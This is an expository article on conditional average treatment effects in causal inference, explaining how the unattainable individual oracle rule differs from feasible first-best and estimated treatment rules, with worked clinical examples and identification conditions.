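# Conditional average treatment effects and the gap between the individual oracle rule and feasible treatment rules

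## Potential outcomes, average effects and treatment rules

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean effect of a treatment among people who share the same recorded characteristics, such as age, diagnosis or test results. Statisticians and economists estimate it to help decide whom to treat. A drug, a training course or a prison sentence may help one person and harm another. A decision maker who could foresee each person's outcome with and without treatment would treat exactly the people who gain. In practice, a physician or an official has only each person's records and some data on how earlier people fared, which can at most support a rule that treats the kinds of people who gain on average. Researchers in statistics, econometrics and decision theory study how much the two rules differ and how much of that difference can be learned from data.

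The idea of potential outcomes goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 essay on crop trials, translated as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990). *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974) extended the idea to studies without random assignment, and *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) presented it as a general model of cause and effect. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) began the study of how to choose treatment rules from sample data.

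### Two outcomes for each person

A person's potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome they would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome they would have without it. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the individual treatment effect. If higher values of Y are better, the treatment helps the person when this effect is positive and hurts them when it is negative.

Holland's example is a fourth grader who could spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, with a test at the end. The effect of the new programme on this child is the difference between the two possible test scores, only one of which will ever be observed. The effect also depends on the alternative. Here "without the treatment" means the standard programme, and the effect could be quite different against some other programme. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Causality*, make the same point about the claim that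 a woman got a good job because she went to college. Y(0), her outcome without college, has no clear meaning until we specify what she would have done instead, such as joining the military or an artists' colony.

The comparison is between two outcomes at the same moment, not between outcomes before and after treatment. Imbens and Rubin treat a person with a headache today and the same person with a headache next week as two different units, because the person's sensitivity to aspirin and the severity of the headache may both have changed.

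Writing only two potential outcomes per person assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether anyone else is treated, and that everyone who is treated gets the same treatment. Imbens and Rubin illustrate the first assumption with two people who have headaches in the same room. One complains so much that the other's headache persists unless the complainer takes an aspirin. The other person then has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of who takes a tablet. The second assumption requires all the tablets to be equally strong.

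The standard definitions also simplify by treating Y(1) and Y(0) as fixed numbers, so that each person has one of each at a given time. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) object in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that the effect on the same person can change over time and can be partly random. They find that different definitions of the effect, applied to the same person in the same study, can differ on whether it is positive, which complicates any attempt to treat "the people it helps".

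### The conditional average treatment effect

Let x stand for everything on record about a person before the decision. Write μ₁(x) for the mean of Y(1) among people with characteristics x, and μ₀(x) for the mean of Y(0) among the same people. The CATE is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x),

where E denotes a mean and the bar means "among people with". Averaging τ(x) over the whole population gives the average treatment effect.

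The second equality holds because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means. It is useful because neither μ₁(x) nor μ₀(x) involves both potential outcomes of any one person. As Holland points out for the overall average, treated people can therefore provide information about μ₁(x) and untreated people about μ₀(x).

Researchers often call estimates of τ(x) "individual treatment effects". Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, argues that they are not, and gives an example where the two differ. Each person has a recorded trait x and an unrecorded trait z, both with mean zero, and the individual effect is 1 + x + z. Suppose x and z have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −1/3. Among people with a given x, z then averages −x, so the CATE τ(x) equals 1 for every x.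 Individual effects still vary widely around 1, and if the traits are normally distributed, about 36 percent of people have a negative effect.

A treatment has a separate CATE for each choice of which traits to record. In another of Vegetabile's models, the individual effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1, where x₁, x₂ and z are independent standard normal traits. An investigator who records only x₁ gets a CATE of x₁² + 1, which is positive for everyone. Recording only x₂ instead gives 3 − x₂², which is negative for the roughly 8 percent of people whose x₂ is more than about 1.73 from zero. Both CATEs are correct averages over the same population, but they would lead to different treatment decisions for some people.

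### Rules and their value

A treatment rule, or policy, is a function π that maps the information available at the time of decision to a treatment choice, with π = 1 for treatment and π = 0 for no treatment. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, describes the decision maker as a planner, such as a physician who sees each patient's history and test results or a judge who sees each offender's record. The planner cannot distinguish between two people with the same x, so a rule that uses only x must treat both, treat neither, or decide by lottery. x excludes any characteristic the planner may not use, such as race.

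The value of a rule is the mean outcome in the population if everyone is treated as the rule says:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, with Y = 1 for patients who recover and Y = 0 for those who do not, a rule's value is the share of patients who would recover under it. If treatment is costly, the planner can subtract the cost from Y, provided both are in the same units. A rule's regret relative to a better rule is the difference between their values.

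A decision maker who ranks rules by V alone is risk-neutral, caring about the mean outcome but not its spread. They are indifferent between a treatment that adds five years to every patient's life and one that adds ten years for half the patients and none for the rest. Most of the literature on treatment rules assumes risk-neutrality.

It is then easy to find the best rule that uses only x. Start from treating no one. Treating the people with characteristics x changes the total by τ(x) times their share of the population, so that

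V(π) = V(treat no one) + E[π(X)τ(X)].

Treating a group raises the value if τ(x) is positive and lowers it if τ(x) is negative, so the best rule treats exactly the groups where τ(x) is positive and achieves the larger of μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) at each x. According to Manski's 2005 book, this group-by-group solution requires that the planner care about the population mean and not about people's relative positions, that any budget be large enough to treat every group that gains, and that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome. With a tighter budget, the groups compete for places, and the sign of τ(x) alone no longer determines which groups to treat.

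| Rule | In words | In symbols | What the decision maker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual oracle rule | Treat a person exactly when that person's own effect is positive | π = 1 if Y(1) − Y(0) > 0, otherwise 0 | Both potential outcomes of every person |
| First-best rule | Treat exactly when the average effect among people with the same x is positive | π*(x) = 1 if τ(x) > 0, otherwise 0 | Each person's x, and the true τ |
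| Estimated rule | Treat exactly when the estimate of that average effect is positive | π̂(x) = 1 if τ̂(x) > 0, otherwise 0 | Each person's x, and data on earlier people |

When the outcome is survival, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes the oracle as giving a new drug only to patients with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, those who would live with it and die without it. Nobody can carry out this rule, because at most one of a patient's two outcomes can be observed. The first-best rule requires less information, but it still requires the true τ, which can be identified from data only under assumptions about how earlier people came to be treated or not, chiefly unconfoundedness and overlap.

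The estimated rule is fully feasible because a decision maker can compute it from data and apply it using only what is known about a person before treatment. Manski (2004) studies rules of this type, which give each person the treatment with the best experimental results among people who match on some or all of the recorded characteristics. In *Who Should Be Treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) instead choose the rule with the highest estimated average welfare from a class of candidate rules, without first estimating τ and using its sign to assign treatment.

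Authors use these labels inconsistently. Cerulli and Caracciolo (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty*, call π* the "first-best or oracle policy", but later use "oracle policy" for the rule based on each person's own Y(1) − Y(0). The second usage is better because π* uses no individual information beyond x. The meaning of "feasible" also varies. For Manski, any function of x is a feasible rule, whether or not the planner has the data to find the best one.

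### A worked example

Suppose that half the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild form, and that the clinic records only which form each patient has. The outcome is recovery.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Chance of recovery with treatment, μ₁ | Chance of recovery without treatment, μ₀ | CATE, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

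Each simple rule has a value that follows directly from the table:

| Rule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Treat no one | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Treat only severe patients | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.65 |

The average treatment effect is zero. A physician who saw only a trial's overall recovery rates, 60 percent in each arm, would have no reason to use or avoid the treatment. When severity is recorded, the first-best rule treats only the severe patients, and 650 of every 1,000 patients recover, compared with 600 if everyone or no one is treated. Treating everyone has a regret of 0.05 relative to the first-best rule. Treating only the mild patients has a value of 0.55. Tossing a coin for each severe patient and leaving the mild ones untreated also does worse than the first-best rule, with a value of 0.625, halfway between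 treating no one and treating all the severe patients.

The same 0.05 is what Manski calls the value of observing the covariate, the largest reduction in the recovery rate that a planner should accept in order to learn which patients are severe. It is positive only because the better choice differs between the two groups. If mild patients recovered with a chance of 0.95 under treatment instead of 0.8, their CATE would be +0.05. The effect would still be larger for severe patients, at twice the size, but knowing severity would have no value because the planner would treat everyone anyway.

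All of this concerns groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, Imbens and Rubin note, there are only four kinds of person. Some recover only with the treatment, some only without it, some either way and some not at all. The treatment helps the first kind and hurts the second. Among severe patients, the 0.4 who recover with treatment are those it helps plus those who recover either way, and the 0.3 who recover without it are those it hurts plus, again, those who recover either way. Subtracting one from the other gives

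τ(severe) = share helped − share hurt = 0.1.

The CATE therefore determines the difference between the share of patients helped and the share hurt, but not the size of either group. The harm rate, which is the share of people who would do worse with the treatment than without it, might be zero among severe patients. It might also be substantial, if the treatment helps a still larger share. In either case, the first-best rule would treat every severe patient and leave every mild patient untreated, including any whom the treatment would have saved. The remaining questions are how many severe patients the treatment hurts and whether any rule could spare them.

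## Why the individual oracle rule cannot be carried out

A rule that spares the severe patients whom the treatment hurts cannot be carried out, for two reasons. First, each past patient showed only one of their two potential outcomes, so even an unlimited trial cannot reveal how many patients the treatment hurts. Second, a physician must decide before either outcome occurs, knowing only x, and patients with the same x can respond differently. Even if the physician knew how many patients the treatment hurts, they would not know which ones.

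### Two populations that no trial can tell apart

No one can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, which Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The problem also limits what anyone can learn about groups. A randomised trial reveals the distribution of Y(1) from its treated arm and that of Y(0) from its untreated arm, but not their joint distribution, which describes how the two outcomes are related in the same people.

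The severe patients recover at a rate of 0.4 with the treatment and 0.3 without it. Either of these populations would produce those rates:

| Kind of patient | Y(1) | Y(0) | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the treatment (helped) | 1 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Recovers only without the treatment (hurt) | 0 | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 30% | 0% |
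| Does not recover either way | 0 | 0 | 60% | 30% |
| **Recovery rate with treatment** | | | 10% + 30% = 40% | 40% + 0% = 40% |
| **Recovery rate without treatment** | | | 0% + 30% = 30% | 30% + 0% = 30% |

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 severe patients to each arm. It will record about 400 recoveries in the treated arm and 300 in the untreated arm, whether the patients come from population A or population B. In population A, 300 of the 400 treated patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment, while in population B none of them would have. A larger trial would only measure the same two recovery rates, 0.4 and 0.3, more precisely. The trial therefore cannot distinguish a treatment that hurts no one from one that hurts three patients in ten. The individual oracle rule would treat 10 percent of severe patients in population A and 40 percent in population B, so nobody could tell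 from the trial how many patients the rule would treat.

Populations A and B are the extremes. Any harm rate from 0 to 30 percent fits the trial results, as long as the share helped is ten points higher. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a similar example from online business, in which the click rate is 50 percent for both the old and new versions of a product. The change may affect nobody, or it may cause half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

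Economists have known about this limit for decades. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, credits Heckman, Smith and Clements with showing that even a trial with perfect compliance and no missing records leaves the distribution of individual effects undetermined, unless researchers add strong assumptions. Molinari also explains that trial data identify the outcomes of any rule that treats everyone with the same x alike, but generally give only a range for rules that vary the treatment among people with the same x. A lottery is an exception because, unlike the individual oracle rule, it selects people without regard to their potential outcomes.

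### What a trial can and cannot reveal

A trial can identify the CATE because each arm supplies one of its two means. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a more general result for losses that depend on both of a person's potential outcomes. Under unconfoundedness and overlap, the data identify the expected loss if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), has this form. Harm does not, because with yes-or-no outcomes a person is harmed when Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)) equals 1, and this product requires both outcomes of the same person.

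The spread of individual effects cannot be identified for the same reason, and *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) treats it as something data can only bound. The variance of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the variance of Y(1) plus the variance of Y(0), minus twice their covariance. The two variances can be estimated from a trial, but the covariance cannot.

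One could try to get around the problem by comparing two different patients with the same x. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the chance that a random treated person recovers and a random untreated person with the same x does not. For the severe patients, that chance is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, but the share of patients helped is 10 percent in population A and 40 percent in population B. The measure would equal that share if Y(1) and Y(0) were independent among people with the same x, which Parnas and colleagues consider unlikely, or if x included every variable that could make a treated patient fare better or worse than an untreated one.

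Suppose a health service replaces one treatment rule based on x with another. The change harms patients who would have recovered under the old rule but do not recover under the new one. For yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, Kallus proves that the data identify the share of patients harmed if and only if, wherever the two rules differ, the outcome under at least one of the treatments is certain given x.

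The proof depends on the width of the range of harm rates consistent with the data. At an x where the rules differ, this width is the smallest of μ₁(x), 1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x) and 1 − μ₀(x). For the severe patients these are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, so the width is 0.3. This equals the difference between the harm rates in populations A and B. The width is zero only if one of the two recovery rates is 0 or 1.

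An example is a disease that nobody survives untreated. The treatment saved every treated survivor, and it cannot have killed anyone who would otherwise have lived. But in such cases the individual oracle rule achieves no more recoveries than the first-best rule, because if either Y(0) or Y(1) is certain for people with a given x, the treatment can only help them or only hurt them. When outcomes are yes-or-no, a trial alone therefore identifies the harm rate only where the two rules are equally good. Elsewhere researchers need added assumptions, such as the one in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) that the same relation between Y(0) and Y(1) holds in several trials.

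### Deciding before the outcome

The timing obstacle can arise even when no data are missing. Suppose that every worker with certain recorded characteristics can have a public job that pays exactly $100 a day. A training course would lead half of them to jobs that pay $60 and the other half to jobs that pay $160. Y(0) is 100 for everyone, so a trial reveals the whole joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). The course lowers daily pay by $40 for half the workers and raises it by $60 for the other half. The CATE is +$10, and the first-best rule enrols everyone, for an average of $110. The individual oracle rule would enrol only the workers who gain, for an average of $130. Nobody can carry out the oracle rule, because nothing recorded before the course distinguishes the two halves.

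The severe patients would pose the same difficulty even if a physician learned that they came from population B. The physician would know that every severe patient had the same 40 percent chance of being helped by the treatment and the same 30 percent chance of being hurt by it. Treating them all would still produce the most recoveries that a rule based on x could achieve, but it would also still hurt 30 percent of these patients.

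Outcomes can reveal whether treatment helps or hurts a person, but only after the treatment decision has been made. Nobody in population B would recover both with and without treatment, so treatment must have helped any treated patient who recovers, and would have hurt any untreated patient who recovers. Holland calls an outcome a post-exposure variable, meaning that its value arises only after the treatment. Koch and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a policy. They let a theoretical policy depend on y₀, y₁ and x so that decision makers can express preferences about individual effects, but note that in practice a policy depends only on x.

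Better records could overcome some of this, but how much depends on whether a person's outcomes are settled in advance. Bynum and colleagues describe a trial of a new school curriculum in which test scores have a purely random component, which could differ if the same school went through the same moment twice. If outcomes contain such a component, even a complete record of a person's present state would not show for certain whether the treatment will help.

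Authors sometimes blame missing data for both obstacles. Kallus writes that it is impossible to establish who is harmed for the same reason that the share harmed is not identifiable. In the training course example, however, a trial reveals the share harmed, while the workers who will lose remain unknown until they take the course. In *Optimal Policy Learning for Multi-Action Treatment with Risk Preference using Stata*, Cerulli (2025) states that the first-best rule requires full knowledge of all potential outcomes. The rule requires only their means at each x, which Cerulli then estimates under unconfoundedness and overlap.

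### Why detailed records do not make a CATE individual

With a yes-or-no outcome, a person's individual effect can only be 1, 0 or −1, so the severe patients' CATE of +0.1 is not the effect on any of them. An average can also mislead when outcomes take many values. Parnas and colleagues imagine a policy that slightly lowers the pay of many workers and greatly raises the pay of a few. If 99 workers in 100 lose $10 a month and one gains $2,000, the mean effect is about +$10, and following a rule based on the CATE would mean adopting a policy that hurts almost everyone.

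Vegetabile traces the confusion to the unconfoundedness assumption. If an unrecorded trait z changes the effect of the treatment but doesn't influence who receives it among people with the same x, the treated and untreated people at that x have the same distribution of z. Comparing their mean outcomes therefore gives the right CATE without any data on z, although the effect on each person still depends on z.

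Vegetabile's simulations show how often the CATE and the individual effect can differ in sign. They use the model from the previous section, in which the individual effect is 1 + x + z, with 1,000 data sets of 2,500 people each. When x and z have a correlation of −0.3, close to the −1/3 of the earlier example, the estimated CATE is very accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.013, but its sign is wrong for more than a third of people. When the correlation is 0.7, the CATE follows individual effects more closely because x is much more informative about z, but its sign is still wrong for just under a fifth of people.

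Bynum and colleagues find similar disagreement using records of New York City's public high schools. They simulate trials of a school programme, with the share of students who take college entrance exams as the outcome. Their CATE is conditional on each school's size, advanced courses and ratio of counsellors to students, but not on neighbourhood poverty or household income, which also affect the outcome. For a large share of schools, the CATE and the school's own effect have opposite signs. Random assignment prevents the missing variables from biasing the CATE, but it does not make the CATE equal to each school's effect. Because the effects come from models fitted to the records, the example shows that this disagreement can occur but does not measure how often it occurs with real programmes.

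More detailed records would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose they were so detailed that no two people matched. The average effect in a group of one is that person's own effect, but the person either received the treatment or did not, so the data contain only one of the two outcomes. A statistical model can estimate the other outcome from similar people, but the estimated effect is then again an average over people who may respond differently.

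The CATE equals each person's effect only when everyone with the same x has the same effect. This is true if the treatment adds a fixed amount to every outcome, or if x captures everything that changes the effect, with nothing left to chance. A fixed effect would shift the whole distribution of outcomes without changing its shape, so a difference in shape between the two arms rules it out. Data cannot confirm a fixed effect, because the shapes can match even when effects vary from person to person, as the example of the clicks shows.

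The first-best rule does as well as the oracle at a given x as long as no one with that x has an effect of the opposite sign to the CATE, even if the effects vary greatly in size.

### The oracle in simulations

A simulation generates both potential outcomes for each person, so the programmer can compute the individual oracle rule. Cerulli and Caracciolo draw 100 values of Y(0) from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and 100 values of Y(1) from a normal distribution with mean 75 and standard deviation 65. There are no covariates and Y(1) has the higher mean, so the first-best rule treats everyone. The oracle rule leaves untreated any simulated person whose Y(1) is lower than their Y(0).

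The oracle's expected value and harm rate depend on how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired, an assumption that real data could not check. Cerulli and Caracciolo draw the two outcomes independently, which implies an expected value of about 85 and a harm rate of about 25 percent. With the same two distributions, pairing the highest values of Y(1) with the highest values of Y(0) would give about 81 and 21 percent, and pairing the highest values of Y(1) with the lowest values of Y(0) would give about 88 and 27 percent. The first-best rule has an expected value of 75 in all three cases. In a simulation of harm, Kallus specifies only the chance of each outcome given x, and points out that the simulated population then has no true harm rate.

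### Three meanings of "oracle"

To the two meanings of "oracle" in Cerulli and Caracciolo, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, add a third. Their oracle uses the probability, at each x, that a person belongs to each of the four response types. It allows a decision maker to give harm and benefit different weights. If treatment is costless, it treats people with characteristics x when

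(weight on benefit) × (share helped at x) ≥ (weight on harm) × (share hurt at x).

With equal weights, the condition reduces to τ(x) ≥ 0, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call that rule an oracle too. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, the rule treats the severe patients in population A, where the weighted benefit is 0.1 and the weighted harm is 0. It does not treat them in population B, where the weighted benefit is 0.4 and the weighted harm is 0.6, and trial data cannot show which decision is right.

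| Rule called an "oracle" | Used by | What the decision maker must know | Could an unlimited trial supply it? | Does everyone with the same x get the same treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on mean outcomes | Cerulli and Caracciolo; Ben-Michael and colleagues, for equal weights | μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) | Yes | Yes |
| Based on response types | Ben-Michael and colleagues, for unequal weights | The probability of each response type at x | Not in general | Yes |
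| Based on individual outcomes | Cerulli and Caracciolo, in their simulation; Koch and colleagues | Both potential outcomes of every person | No | No |

A decision maker who knew the probability of each response type would have solved the missing data problem but not the timing problem, and would still have to treat all severe patients alike. The meaning of "oracle" also matters when authors report regret. Regret relative to the rule based on mean outcomes can shrink towards zero with enough suitable data, but regret relative to the individual oracle rule stays above zero in any population where the treatment helps some people and hurts others with the same x.

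## How unconfoundedness and overlap make the first-best rule estimable

Researchers can learn the first-best rule from data because it depends only on μ₁(x) and μ₀(x), the mean outcomes with and without treatment among people with characteristics x. Showing this requires proving that no other rule based on x has a higher value, and that both means can be recovered from records showing one outcome per person. The second proof needs assumptions about how the people in those records came to receive the treatment.

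### Why no rule based on x does better

The value of a rule, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], is a mean over the whole population. By the law of iterated expectations, it equals the average of the means within groups of people who share the same x:

V(π) = E[ E[Y(π(X)) | X] ] = E[ π(X)μ₁(X) + (1 − π(X))μ₀(X) ].

The mean within a group is μ₁(x) if the rule treats the group and μ₀(x) if it does not. A lottery that treats some of the group gives a mean between the two. No choice can therefore do better than the larger of μ₁(x) and μ₀(x), and every rule satisfies

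V(π) ≤ E[ max{μ₁(X), μ₀(X)} ].

Treating exactly when τ(x) is positive achieves the larger mean in every group, so it reaches this ceiling. Where τ(x) is zero, both choices are equally good. Cerulli and Caracciolo give the same argument for any finite number of treatments, where the best rule picks the treatment with the highest mean at each x. In the running example, the larger means are 0.4 for severe patients and 0.9 for mild ones, so the ceiling is 0.65.

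The proof also shows what a wrong choice costs. A rule that makes the wrong choice for a group loses the absolute value of τ(x) per person, so its regret relative to the first-best rule is

V(π*) − V(π) = E[ |τ(X)| × 1{π(X) ≠ π*(X)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Treating everyone in the running example is wrong for the mild half of patients, at a cost of 0.1 each, which gives the regret of 0.05 found earlier.

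A risk-neutral planner does not need the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), because each person contributes only one potential outcome to V(π), either Y(1) if the rule treats them or Y(0) if it does not. The planner would therefore treat the severe patients in both population A and population B.

Kallus points out that with yes-or-no outcomes, the first-best rule also gives the fewest people the treatment that is worse for them. Treating a group is a mistake for those the treatment hurts, and not treating it is a mistake for those the treatment would help. Since τ(x) is the share helped minus the share hurt, its sign shows which choice leads to fewer mistakes, though not how many. This does not carry over to outcomes with many values, because one large gain can outweigh many small losses.

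### From potential outcomes to records

Let T be the treatment a person in the data received, with T = 1 for treatment and T = 0 for none, and let Y be the outcome on record. For either treatment a, the mean potential outcome at x becomes a mean of recorded outcomes in two steps:

μₐ(x) = E[Y(a) | X = x], by definition;

E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x, T = a], by unconfoundedness;

E[Y(a) | X = x, T = a] = E[Y | X = x, T = a], by consistency.

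Overlap ensures that there are people with characteristics x who received a, so that the means on the right exist. Subtracting the result for a = 0 from the result for a = 1 gives

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, T = 1] − E[Y | X = x, T = 0],

which contains nothing but recorded quantities. Imbens (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects under Exogeneity*, sets out this derivation and traces the formal statement of unconfoundedness to Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. Rosenbaum and Rubin call treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when unconfoundedness and overlap both hold.

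Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a person who received treatment a is that person's Y(a). It combines the earlier assumptions that people do not affect each other's outcomes and that the treatment has a single version. Rosenbaum and Rubin warn that the first assumption may fail if people compete for resources. Suppose a training course helps 50 people find work in a town with a fixed number of vacancies. They take jobs that others would have had, so enrolling the whole town would not repeat the gain.

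*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) cautions that consistency, which may seem trivial, can fail if the treatment is defined too vaguely. If hospital records list only "surgery" for two operations with different success rates, the mean outcome after surgery depends on how often surgeons chose each one, so a rule that prescribes "surgery" has no definite value.

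Unconfoundedness says that among people with the same x, the treatment received is independent of the pair of potential outcomes:

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ T | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". It allows the treated people at x to stand in for everyone at x when estimating μ₁(x), and the untreated people to do so for μ₀(x). It does not say that treatment is unrelated to the recorded outcome Y. If the treatment works, treated people will do better than untreated people with the same x. Unconfoundedness requires only that the two groups would have done equally well if they had received the same treatment. Imbens adds that the treatment must not affect the characteristics in x, although x may include earlier values of the outcome, such as last year's earnings.

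Some economists object to unconfoundedness because people choose treatments they expect to gain from, which would make their choices depend on their potential outcomes. Imbens replies that people with the same x may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In one example, firms decide whether to adopt a new technology by weighing the extra output they expect against a cost that differs between firms and that the researcher does not observe. If these costs are unrelated to how much a firm would produce with or without the technology, unconfoundedness holds for output. It need not hold for profit, because the cost affects both the firm's decision and its profit. Whether unconfoundedness is plausible can therefore depend on which outcome the planner cares about.

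Overlap requires the propensity score, e(x), to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If every severe patient had received the treatment, e(severe) would be 1 and the records would contain no untreated severe patients from which to estimate μ₀(severe). Overlap involves only recorded variables, so investigators can look for it in their data, although Imbens notes that no direct statistical test exists. Methods often require a stronger condition. *Orthogonal Inference for Conditional Z-Estimation without Cross-Fitting* (2026), for instance, assumes that the propensity score stays at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

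### The running example with confounded data

Suppose the clinic has no trial, only records of 1,000 past patients, half severe and half mild. Its physicians gave the treatment to 80 percent of severe patients and 20 percent of mild ones. Within each severity, who received it had nothing to do with how they would fare. With the recovery rates from the original example, the records look like this:

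| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Rate | Untreated | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| All | 500 | 240 | 0.48 | 500 | 390 | 0.78 |

The bottom row suggests that the treatment lowers the recovery rate by 30 percentage points and that nobody should receive it. The rows for each severity level give the correct CATEs, +0.1 for severe patients and −0.1 for the others, so the first-best rule is to treat only severe patients.

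The raw comparison is misleading because four in five treated patients were severe, compared with one in five untreated patients. Without the treatment, the treated patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. They actually recovered at a rate of 0.48, so the treatment raised their recovery rate by 6 percentage points. The untreated patients recovered at a rate of 0.78, which is 36 points above 0.42, because most of them had the mild form. The apparent loss of 30 points is the 6-point gain from treatment minus this 36-point difference.

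The physicians' existing practice produced 630 recoveries per 1,000 patients. Acting on the raw comparison by treating nobody would reduce this to 600, while the first-best rule would raise it to 650.

The clinic might need a rule that ignores severity, perhaps because the people applying it cannot measure severity in time. Investigators should still use severity in the analysis if the research records contain it. *Orthogonal Inference for Conditional Z-Estimation without Cross-Fitting* separates the characteristics x for which it reports effects from the further characteristics z that investigators need for unconfoundedness. Averaging the effects over z among people with the same x gives τ(x). For the clinic, this gives the correct average effect of zero instead of the raw difference of −0.30. Investigators can adjust for a characteristic such as race in the same way, even if the planner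 is not allowed to use it to choose treatments.

### Weighting by the propensity score

An equivalent formula uses all the records at x but gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was uncommon for their characteristics. The product TY equals Y for treated people and 0 for everyone else, so its mean at x is the share treated multiplied by their mean outcome, e(x)μ₁(x). Dividing by e(x) leaves μ₁(x), and the same reasoning for untreated people gives μ₀(x):

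μ₁(x) = E[ TY / e(X) | X = x ],

μ₀(x) = E[ (1 − T)Y / (1 − e(X)) | X = x ].

The same weights give the value of any rule directly, as in one of the estimators that Cerulli describes:

V(π) = E[ Y × 1{T = π(X)} / P(T = π(X) | X) ].

This formula keeps only the people whose treatment matched the rule's choice and divides each outcome by the chance of that match. To evaluate treating everyone, the clinic would keep its 500 treated patients. The 160 severe patients who recovered each count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and the 80 mild patients who recovered each count as 1/0.2 = 5. The total is 200 + 400 = 600 recoveries per 1,000 patients, which gives the correct value of 0.60 instead of the raw 0.48. For the first-best rule, the clinic would keep the treated severe patients and the untreated mild ones. Their 160 + 360 = 520 recoveries each count as 1.25, giving 650. Without overlap, the chance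 of a match could be zero for some patients, and the formula would fail.

Rosenbaum and Rubin prove that if unconfoundedness holds given x, it also holds given the propensity score alone. Investigators can then compare treated and untreated people with the same score, even if their characteristics differ, and obtain the average effect among people with that score. This helps when x contains dozens of variables and the goal is an average effect, but it is not enough for the first-best rule. If the physicians had treated half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones, every patient would have had a score of 0.5. A comparison at that score would correctly show an average effect of zero, but it would not reveal that the treatment raises recovery in one group and lowers it in the other.

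### Weaker conditions that are enough

Full independence is more than the derivation needs. The unconfoundedness step replaces one mean with another, so it is enough that the mean of each potential outcome is the same for treated and untreated people at x:

E[Y(a) | X = x, T = 1] = E[Y(a) | X = x, T = 0], for a = 1 and a = 0.

Imbens doubts that this weaker condition, called mean independence, helps much in practice, because a convincing argument for it usually supports full independence equally well. Mean independence also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose treated and untreated workers with the same x have the same mean potential pay, but potential pay varies more among the treated. Comparing mean pay then gives the right CATE, but comparing mean log pay generally does not. This problem does not arise for a yes-or-no outcome, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

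The rule requires only the sign of τ(x). Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, stress that a more accurate estimate of an effect can lead to a worse decision. For severe patients, whose true CATE is +0.1, an estimate of −0.01 is closer than an estimate of +0.25 (off by 0.11 rather than 0.15), but it leads the physician to withhold a treatment that would help. If treatment has a cost that the outcome does not already include, the physician should compare τ(x) with that cost instead of with zero. When the outcome is something bad, such as death from lung cancer by a certain date, the rule is to treat when τ(x) is negative.

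Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that confounded data can support good decisions even when they give biased effects. A bias that exaggerates a positive effect does not change the decision, and large confounded data sets may give steadier estimates than a small trial. In their example, the advertising platform Criteo showed advertisements at random to 85 percent of about 14 million users. A model that predicted purchases using only data from the unexposed users chose whom to target at least as well as a model of the advertisement's effect. This example concerns ranking users, not finding the sign of each effect, and likely buyers happened to be the users whom the advertisement influenced most. A planner with confounded records can rely on the sign of an estimate only with some outside reason to think that the bias has not reversed it.

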